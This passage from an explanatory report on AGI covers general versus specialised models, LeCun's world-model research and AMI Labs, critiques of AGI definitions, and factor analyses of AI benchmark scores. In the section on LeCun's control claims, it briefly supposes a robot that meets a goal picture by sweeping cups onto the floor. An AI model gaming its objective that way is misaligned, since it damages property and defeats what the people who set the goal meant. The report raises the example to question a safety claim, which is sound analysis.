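If the gap is 1 and data are scarce, with a noise variance of 1, sharing reduces the error from 1 to 0.75. With four times as much data, the variance falls to 0.25 and sharing raises the error from 0.25 to 0.375. Sharing therefore helps unless the tasks differ and each has plenty of data.

Real networks are less rigid, because a large one can set aside some parameters for each task. In 2020, researchers at Facebook trained language models of a fixed size on more and more languages. Languages with little text at first gained from training alongside similar ones, but beyond a certain number of languages, overall performance fell. Making the model larger reduced this decline.

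*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general model that predicts the combined data from all its tasks as well as possible also matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a model. It does imply that any disadvantage of a general model comes from limits on size, data and training, which developers can often relax by spending more.

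Breadth can also hurt performance when a trained model is used. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models as agents in settings made for one domain and in a general setting. Most did substantially worse in the general setting, with average relative drops of 10% to 30%. The models were the same in both settings, so interference during training cannot explain the drops. They suggest that a narrow set-up helps even when the model is general.

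### Networks with specialised parts

Some networks reduce interference by giving different inputs to different parts. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one or a few of several blocks of parameters, called experts. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. The network can therefore store far more than it computes with at each step, though all the parameters must still fit in memory.

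Goldfeder and colleagues call this design an acknowledgement that generality has limits, since such models do best by specialising internally. The design shows that using every parameter for every input is wasteful, but its experts, unlike AlphaFold, are not separate specialists. They train together, share other parts of the network and rarely match the fields people would name. Mistral's researchers looked for experts devoted to topics such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. The router's choices depended more on grammar and layout.

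Developers can also divide the work by hand. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which breaks the proof that a program is correct into smaller goals and sends them to four specialist agents. On problems that both systems solved, CoCo-Prover cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest competing method. This is good evidence for specialised parts, but the system as a whole is broader than its parts, since it covers every goal that any of them can handle.

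### Recent comparisons

The cleanest way to compare general and specialised models is to train a copy of a general model further on a single field and test it against the original. The two are the same size and need the same computing power to run, but the specialist has had extra training. Medicine offers several such comparisons, and they give little support to specialisation. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested models on the critical reading of biomedical articles and found a significant difference in only one of its pairs. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart. The extra training had put too much weight on the components that react to jargon and made the model overconfident about specialist terms, without reorganising what it knew.

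General models also usually outperform specialised ones when the models compared are unrelated, but differences in size and training make it hard to tell why. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models, and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. The paper describes medical models as efficient because the 27-billion-parameter Med-Gemma scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Qwen3-14B, a general model about half the size of Med-Gemma, scored 15.4%. On questions about scientific experiments, *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports an average of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four science models, but warns that it did not separate the effect of specialisation from those of scale and training.

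A little specialisation can help a general model. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) gave limited medical training to general models that handle images and text. The adapted models significantly outperformed ready-made medical models overall, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of medical data than medical models given the same training. On one especially hard set of questions, however, they performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a general model.

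The evidence on commercial tools for doctors is more mixed. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters at several centres preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking's answers to those of two medical tools, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed. But the experts in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) ranked OpenEvidence first on real questions from clinicians. The questions and competitors differed, so the results don't strictly conflict. OpenEvidence draws its answers from medical literature, which may help more with everyday clinical questions than specialised training would.

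In 2025, OpenAI published a direct comparison of a specialised and a general model in programming. It had trained a version of its o1 model further on coding and given it hand-made strategies for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it placed in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules. The later o3, a general model, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without those strategies. However, o3 was also more capable to begin with, and the two models did not have equal budgets.

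Formal mathematics suits specialists better because a program called Lean can check every step of a proof, which gives unlimited, reliable feedback for training. PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from a difficult American university competition. The table shows a selection of results on it as of January 2026, taken from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

| System | Problems solved | Budget |
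|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover, limit of $1,400 | 668 | $68 on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip per problem |
| Aleph Prover, limit of $100 | 500 | $23 on average |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | One attempt with about 100 tool calls |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 7 | 512 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | One attempt |

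The results don't clearly favour specialised systems. The general Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only three problems, but it had one attempt at each, and Goedel-Prover-SFT, a model trained for proofs, solved only seven with 512 attempts at each. Ax-Prover, which gives a general language model access to Lean's tools, solved more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained for formal proofs. Hilbert combines a general reasoning model with a specialised prover. Spending also matters, as Aleph Prover solved 168 more problems when its average spending tripled.

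General models with the right tools have since done very well. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a general coding agent to write proofs. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Half took about an hour and a half or less, but one took 34 hours. Access to a proof checker and enough time to use it seem to matter most in formal mathematics, and a general model can have both.

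### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Programs built on researchers' understanding of chess, speech or vision improved quickly at first, but later lost to programs that relied on large-scale search or learning.

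Goldfeder and colleagues accept this argument but don't think it counts against specialised systems, because they distinguish developers' knowledge of a domain from a system's concentration on it. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein folder, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

A general learning method can produce specialised systems, as DeepMind's AlphaZero shows. The same method mastered chess, shogi and Go with no human knowledge beyond the rules, as Sutton would predict, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

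The bitter lesson therefore doesn't show whether general or specialised systems are better. The medical comparisons are more direct evidence, and in them the models often gained little or nothing from specialising in medicine. Unlike chess, which requires no outside knowledge, answering a doctor's question may require anatomy, statistics, ordinary language and common sense. A model that has learned from all kinds of text already has much of what it needs.

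### When to expect a specialist to win

The evidence favours a specialist when a task is narrow and stable, has plenty of its own data or reliable feedback, and shares little with other tasks, as with chess and protein folding. Specialists also have an advantage when speed, memory or running costs are tight, because a small program built for one task can leave out the knowledge that other tasks require. If a company will repeat a task millions of times, the savings can easily pay for a dedicated system.

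A general system should do better when data on the task are scarce, when the task draws on many kinds of knowledge, or when nobody can predict what users will ask. It also has the advantage when one organisation needs many related tasks done, since the organisation pays only once for what the tasks share. But a general model may beat a specialist simply because a richer company trained it, and few published comparisons hold spending equal.

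Even if specialists beat general systems at every task, AGI could still be a coherent goal, because human-level ability across many tasks does not require the best result at any of them. A general system can also use specialists. A language model asked about a protein's shape could run AlphaFold and explain the result. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend combining specialists where necessary. In a test of the range of tasks a system can do, protein folding would count for the combined system but not for the language model alone, so anyone who reports the result has to say which they tested.

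## What would replace AGI as a goal?

Yann LeCun has proposed two replacements for AGI. Advanced machine intelligence (AMI), his name for the kind of system he wants to build, has no required level of ability. Superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which he and three co-authors introduced in February 2026, is a goal defined by what a system can learn to do, and it does have a required level. But SAI shares some of the faults its proposers find in AGI, and a machine that achieved it would count as AGI under several existing definitions.

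### From autonomous to advanced machine intelligence

In 2022 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He wanted machines that can reason, plan, and learn as efficiently as people and animals. He called them "autonomous" because built-in objectives would drive their behaviour, rather than a fixed program or rewards from a trainer.

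The paper sketches a machine with six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts what would happen if the machine took them, and a cost module scores how bad the outcome would be. The actor revises its proposal until the predicted cost is low. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other five parts to the task. A robot carrying a glass across a room could reject a route past a cat because its world model predicts a collision, without having to try the route first.

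By February 2025 LeCun was saying "advanced" instead of "autonomous". In the Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, he said that Meta pronounced the abbreviation "ami", the French for friend. He asked for systems that

- learn world models from sensory input, for example intuitive physics from video;
- have a consistent memory;
- plan actions to fulfil an objective, possibly hierarchically;
- reason;
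- are controllable and safe by design.

Hierarchical planning means choosing the large steps before the small ones. Someone travelling from New York to Paris decides to fly before working out how to get to the airport, and nobody plans the whole trip as a series of muscle movements.

The list is easier to understand as a set of complaints about large language models, which learn mostly from text, do not automatically retain what they learn while being used, and produce answers one token at a time. Developers make these models safer by fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good behaviour, but LeCun thinks safety should come from the design instead. In a May 2025 interview, he said that making language models bigger would never be enough to reach human-level AI.

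### Prediction without the details

LeCun's preferred way to learn a world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which addresses a difficulty in predicting video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited. Video has far too many possible next frames for that, and most of the differences between them don't matter.

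In a hypothetical video, a ball rolls along the ground in front of a tree. Each frame has 1,000 pixels, which are either black (0) or white (1). The leaves take up 900 of them and flicker at random. The other 100 show plain ground and the ball, which covers 10 pixels. If a program has to predict every pixel, its best guess for each leaf pixel is grey (0.5). That gives a squared error of 0.25 per leaf pixel, or 225 in total.

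If the program also puts the ball in the right place, its total error stays at 225. If it puts the ball somewhere completely wrong, it gets another 20 pixels wrong: the 10 where it predicted the ball and the 10 where the ball is. That raises its error to 245. So a program that can't predict where the ball is going has only 9% more error than one that predicts it perfectly, and training does little to correct it.

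A JEPA predicts the embedding of the next frame instead of its pixels. An embedding is a short list of numbers that one network, the encoder, produces from a frame. A second network, the predictor, uses the current frame's embedding to predict the next one. Training compares the predicted embedding with the actual one, so details that the encoder left out don't add to the error. Prediction would be easy if the encoder kept the ball's position and speed and left out the leaves.

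An encoder that gave every frame the same embedding would make prediction even easier. The predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs aims to prevent it. One remedy, SIGReg, penalises the encoder unless the embeddings of different inputs spread out evenly in all directions. According to The French Tech Journal's *Observatory*, which follows the research of LeCun's company, the JEPA researcher Randall Balestriero has repeatedly endorsed SIGReg as the key to stable training. A subtler risk is that the encoder may discard something that is hard to predict but very important, such as a child who might run into the road.

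Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, applied the method to real video. According to the abstract, reproduced by Language Log, the researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. They then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video so that it could predict how an arm's movements would change a scene. The researchers gave the system a picture of the desired result, and it looked for movements whose predicted outcome resembled the picture. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although the system had no training on data from robots in those laboratories or on the particular tasks.

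Picking up and placing objects is a narrow set of skills, and a million hours of video is about 114 years of viewing. But 62 hours is very little robot data, so the result supports LeCun's claim that a model can learn most of what it needs by watching. The broadly trained V-JEPA 2 also outperformed earlier systems built specifically to predict what a person in a kitchen video would do next, which is awkward for a paper that argues AI should embrace specialisation.

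Other groups also plan with learned world models. tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, a Croatian summary of a BBC article, traces much of the current interest to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued that a machine could learn to act inside its own learned simulation. In 2025 a version of Google's Dreamer worked out how to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by simulating possible futures. So this approach has worked in a complicated game and, on a small scale, with real robots.

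### A research programme without a finishing line

The properties LeCun wants AMI to have describe how a system should work, and they all come in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner builds a map of a flat from its sensors, remembers the map, plans a route and returns to its dock on command. It hardly reasons, but the list sets no minimum for how much a system should reason or how much of the world its model should cover.

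Unlike AMI, AGI is usually defined by a level of performance, however vague, and the definition leaves open how to reach it. A research programme can do without a finishing line, as cancer research does. But AMI cannot replace AGI in a forecast or a contract, because there is no agreed point at which it would have been achieved. LeCun informally uses animals as benchmarks. He has long compared machines unfavourably with cats, and he told the BBC that no robot yet understands the physical world as well as a rat.

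"World model" is also about as ambiguous as "general intelligence". *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes LeCun's complaint that the term is becoming a buzzword. He uses it for whatever lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs also builds world models, calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI. Her own description covers how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. A program could draw that garden well but be unable to predict what would happen if a robot leaned on the fence, which LeCun's definition would require.

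LeCun's claims about control need the most caution. In a Newsweek interview quoted in VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world*, he said of JEPA-based systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", meaning the goals people give them. Goals are easier to state explicitly for a system that chooses actions by minimising a cost than for a language model, but people still have to state them properly. A robot given a picture of an empty table as its goal could match it by sweeping the cups onto the floor, unless its cost function also penalised breaking them. The system could also choose a harmful action because its world model predicted the wrong outcome.

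### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and incorporated Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris the following month. He is its executive chairman and still teaches at New York University. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes the chief executive, Alex LeBrun, as a serial entrepreneur. In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors included Nvidia and the fund that manages Jeff Bezos's private wealth.

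AMI Labs has kept LeCun's list almost intact. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*, the company wants to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, reason and plan, and remain controllable and safe. It planned to start with research and work with commercial partners only gradually. Possible uses include robotics, industry and digital simulation.

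AMI Labs has been less hostile to language models than LeCun's reputation suggests. In July 2026 LeBrun told TechCrunch that world models complement language models and do not replace them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun explained to the RAISE conference that same month why he thinks language models are a dead end. The two positions are compatible if he means a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, since language models could fall short of that and still write good code. V-JEPA 2 worked well when combined with a language model to answer questions about videos.

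The results so far are mostly theoretical. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* records formal papers on JEPA in the spring of 2026, but no trained model that others could download and no demonstration. The healthcare company Nabla has announced an exclusive partnership to build on AMI Labs' models. LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI Labs would refine its model for the rest of the year and that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October, he praised Korea's manufacturing strengths and AI talent as a basis for building world models.

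FutureSearch's median estimate for AMI Labs' first public product or model is May 2028, with an 80% range from March 2027 to January 2031. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, so a supporter of LeCun might choose a higher number. AMI Labs has not yet produced evidence that its approach is better or worse than language models.

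The French Tech Journal reports that the company argues one framework can be extended to robotics, finance and driving, and is not building a separate model for each. If that worked, many people would call the result fairly general.

### What the SAI paper proposes

Unlike AMI, SAI is meant as a goal for the whole field. Goldfeder and colleagues build up to it through five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
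2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for SAI instead, which favours self-supervised learning and world models.

The second position is hard to dispute, and even defenders of AGI accept the third. The first depends on what we compare humans with, as LeCun's arguments about chess and the optic nerve show. So the case for SAI depends mainly on whether the existing definitions fail and whether SAI does better.

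The paper maps the definitions on two axes. One runs from doing tasks to learning them. The other is scope, with four settings: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. The definitions form three clusters. "Adaptive generalists" emphasise efficient learning in open-ended environments, "cognitive mirrors" aim to reproduce the breadth of human thought, and "economic engines" aim to do valuable work.

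The paper considers a third axis, whether the system has subjective experience, but leaves it out because no test could determine this. The other two axes are useful even to someone who rejects SAI, because they make it easy to see whether two people mean the same thing by AGI.

### The verdicts on other definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues judge definitions by their feasibility, consistency and assessability. By consistency they mean that a definition claiming generality has to be general in a meaningful way. To be assessable, a definition must offer clear intermediate goals and a way to measure progress.

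The paper evaluates definitions by several people already mentioned in this report, as well as two others. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI in 2025 by comparison with an educated adult, and the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency at acquiring skills. For each definition that fails, the paper gives only one reason, though it notes that some fail in several ways.

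| Source | What the system must do | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human thinking is not general |
| Hassabis | Do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent | Covers only humans, and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet | Acquire skills efficiently over a range of tasks | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
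| Morris and colleagues | Do a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Too much to perform with finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Covers every computable environment |
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent in one place, not assessable in another | Covers only some tasks; would need an ever-growing set of tests |

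The paper's table of verdicts lists OpenAI's definition twice, once under OpenAI's name and once as if it belonged to Morris and colleagues, who had discussed it as one definition among several. One verdict is that the definition is inconsistent, and the other is that it is hard to assess. Both can be true, but the duplication makes the survey look larger than it is and shows how much the recorded failure depended on which fault the table highlighted.

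The bigger problem is that no definition containing the word "general" can meet both of the first two criteria. By the paper's standards, a definition that covers every computable task is infeasible, and one that covers anything less is not truly general and therefore inconsistent. The criteria exclude Ben Goertzel's view that systems can be more or less general, and the paper gives no argument for excluding it.

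The paper also uses "inconsistent" in an unusual sense, since asking a machine to match an educated adult involves no contradiction. Its objection is to the label. The same requirement would have been consistent if Hendrycks and his colleagues had called their target "human-level AI".

The verdict on Morris and colleagues is weaker still because it relies on the argument from finite energy. That argument assumes infinitely many tasks, but a wide range of tasks need not be infinite. The objection to Legg and Hutter has a similar flaw, since their measure is a scale and does not require a high score everywhere. As they acknowledged, though, practical problems would have to be solved before their measure could become a test.

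Assessability is the most useful of the three criteria. Someone who claims a machine will outperform humans at most valuable work should say which work counts and who checks the claim.

### SAI under the same criteria

The paper defines SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. SAI is measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

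SAI is a more feasible goal than doing everything at once. A system that only has to be able to learn each task can forget one before learning the next, so it needs far less memory than a system that must hold every skill simultaneously. The paper says that SAI need not master the whole range of human skills. This is an advantage of defining a goal by learning, although Chollet's definition has it too.

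Taken literally, however, SAI requires some things that no machine could do. Careful adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can learn to play it better. Requiring machines to "match or exceed" humans would fix this. The definition also doesn't specify whether "humans" means ordinary people or the best in the world, which makes a big difference in chess or surgery.

The paper also describes its scope inconsistently. Its formal definition covers any task that humans can do, but its abstract covers only the important ones. Whistling a tune through one's teeth falls under the definition but probably not the abstract. The difference matters more for skills whose importance people dispute, such as telling a good bedtime story. A system must be able to learn such a skill to meet the formal definition, but the abstract's wording lets its developer decide that the skill doesn't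 count.

Among tasks that humans cannot do, SAI covers only those that have utility. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument.

The utility requirement is hard to separate from SAI because it keeps SAI feasible. Without it, the definition would include the endless useless tasks that the paper objects to in other definitions. The choice of how to measure utility also affects what people would build. A system that predicts which advertisement a person will click has obvious economic value, while one that helps a lonely person for free may have little, though a vote might rank the second system higher.

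SAI meets the consistency criterion more easily than the others because it never claims to be general. But its range is at least as wide as that of the definitions it is meant to replace. Its proponents say it is closest to Chollet's definition, except that they won't call it general and don't want to benchmark progress against human intelligence. The second difference is smaller than it sounds, since SAI's definition includes "exceed humans at any task humans can do", which is a comparison with humans. They allow that human performance can be a useful reference early in development, but their definition still uses it to judge the end result.

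Assessment is less straightforward than the paper suggests. An evaluator can record learning speed, though measuring it fairly is a separate problem. But the metric measures how fast a system learns, while the definition is about what it can learn. Suppose one system learns five tasks in an hour each and can never learn a sixth, while another learns all six in ten hours each. The first is faster on the tasks it can learn, but the second comes closer to the definition. The paper gives no minimum speed and no rule for trading speed against range.

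An evaluator would also have to find out whether a system can learn *any* human task. Testing how fast it learns each one would take even longer than the endless performance tests the paper objects to. A sensible evaluator would test a random sample of unfamiliar tasks and generalise from the results. OpenAI could do the same by drawing its tasks at random from a list of paid occupations.

### Does SAI point towards world models?

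The fifth position pairs the goal with a method, self-supervised learning, which trains a system to predict missing parts of its data and so needs no human labels. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a fast learner needs general knowledge to start from, and that self-supervised learning can extract it from any data with some internal structure. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer a JEPA to a language model, because language models also learn from text by self-supervised learning. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves credit the method with the rise of language models.

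Its argument against language models is about accumulating errors. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, and any error spoils the answer, the probability that n tokens are all correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time, so a language model should be very bad at long tasks.

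The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that every error is fatal. But a model that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them can make many and still succeed. The coding agent that solved the 2025 Putnam problems, for instance, had a proof checker to reject its bad steps. Errors also build up when a world model predicts ten steps ahead, since each prediction builds on the last, so it too needs a way to correct itself, such as observing the world again after every action.

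World models may still prove the better route to fast learning, especially in robotics. But the authors state that SAI does not dictate an architecture, and they reject the idea that one paradigm is superior to all others. They worry that the concentration on language models has narrowed research, and hope that a goal based on specialisation would encourage more variety. By their definition, a language model that learned new tasks faster than any JEPA would be closer to SAI. Someone could therefore accept SAI as a goal and reject LeCun's research programme, or the reverse.

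### Does the name of the goal matter?

The dispute can look like one about words, since LeCun has said he expects machines to become as intelligent as humans in every domain. The definition of SAI supports that reading. A machine that could learn to exceed people at any task they can do could also learn to match them, so it would satisfy any definition of AGI that asks for human-level learning across the human range. An argument for SAI therefore cannot consistently claim that this kind of AGI is impossible, because SAI would then be impossible too.

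Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only a matter of semantics, and reply that semantics are extremely important when the words define the goal of an entire field. In their view, a mistaken idea of generality obscures how to build such an intelligence and encourages people to aim only at imitating humans when machines could do much more.

The paper gives no example of a laboratory that chose a worse project because it believed in AGI. AlphaFold, the paper's preferred example of a specialist system, is a counterexample. It came from DeepMind, whose co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis are both proponents of AGI. Aiming at AGI did not stop DeepMind from working on a problem that no human could solve unaided. Most definitions of AGI also treat human ability as a minimum and set no upper limit.

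Vague wording does cause trouble, though. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Listeners could not check the claim, or even tell whether both men meant the same thing. Changing the name to SAI would not have helped, because an executive could announce its arrival just as freely until somebody settles which tasks have utility and how quickly a system must learn them.

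## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

If the AI models that are best at mathematics are usually also the best at coding and biology, a single score is a good summary of a model's abilities. Researchers have looked for this pattern by applying factor analysis to AI models instead of people, with benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in place of IQ subtests. Most have found a positive manifold and a strong general factor. But the same result would appear if developers improved many separate abilities at once. And a model whose abilities all improve can still be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

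### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They named these reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which is skill at predicting text. The sample was small for factor analysis, so they checked the result with a second statistical method. The language-modelling factor may partly reflect a difference in scoring, because many of its tasks measured how well a model predicted a text, whereas most of the other tasks counted correct answers.

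Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed models that were too similar to others. That left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. They matched the tests to four broad abilities from the CHC model: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, whereas g usually accounts for 40 to 50% in people. Models with more parameters tended to have higher general scores, though the benefit of extra parameters shrank as models grew.

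Gignac and Szodorai had already proposed that AGI should mean a positive manifold among AI systems, whatever their level of ability. By that definition, a collection of weak models could show AGI, just as g appears among people of low as well as high ability. Few people who announce AGI mean this, and Ilić and Gignac used the term "artificial general ability" instead. They left open whether the models were intelligent or had only acquired a lot of knowledge.

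Other researchers found similar patterns in 2024. Ruan and colleagues reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few principal components and used them to predict its results on other tasks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reported that one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests of models' abilities in Danish.

### Newer studies

The general factor has remained strong in larger and more recent samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five of its core tests. Among those, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

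*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 sets of reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and compared six possible structures. It settled on one in which a model's answer to a question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the question's benchmark.

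| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, about 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% of variance |
| Kearns | A large sample from a public leaderboard | 19 | Largest of five factors, 72% of shared variance |
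| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | General factor plus one for each benchmark |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Kearns's 72%, for example, leaves out variation specific to a single test. The studies also overlap, since Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all used results that Hugging Face published. Even so, a general factor usually accounts for a larger share of the differences between models than g does of the differences between people.

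### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

As models improve, benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between them, so old and new models are rarely tested on the same ones. The research organisation Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare them anyway. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which relies on models that have taken several tests. If model A has taken an easy test and a hard one, its two scores indicate how much harder the second test is. Epoch can then compare model B, which took only the hard test, with models that took only the easy one.

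Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. The benchmark WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it. A model would have to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

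A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. No value marks human level, but a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders, which is necessary for one number to summarise the results well. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, partly because Epoch calculates the index from them. Its lowest correlation is 0.46, so it is a poor guide to at least one benchmark.

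Epoch AI also calculates scores for particular fields. A model with a general ECI of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, which means it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even though it is very capable in its own field.

### What the first dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns that a single score misses. In a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI, the first component explained about half the variance, less than in most of the other studies. This may be because Epoch's benchmarks were more varied than most, ranging from science questions to computer-aided design. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models, which probably smoothed out some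 of the models' peculiarities.

All the benchmarks counted positively towards the first component. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using a computer to carry out long tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst who found this pattern recognised it as that of Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

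Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch distinguishes two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claude's uneven progress in software and mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world.

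Krakauer argues that specialisation is increasing. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among those since September 2024. The last group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. When he added the models one at a time to a single growing sample, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance.

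He also reports that the correlations between five benchmarks became mostly negative, averaging −0.24, once he removed the first component. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between abilities, because the calculation nearly guarantees it. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so removing it makes each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. For five tests with equal weights and equal remaining variance, the average correlation must be −1/4, whatever the tests measure. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding.

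### Why a common factor may not be a common ability

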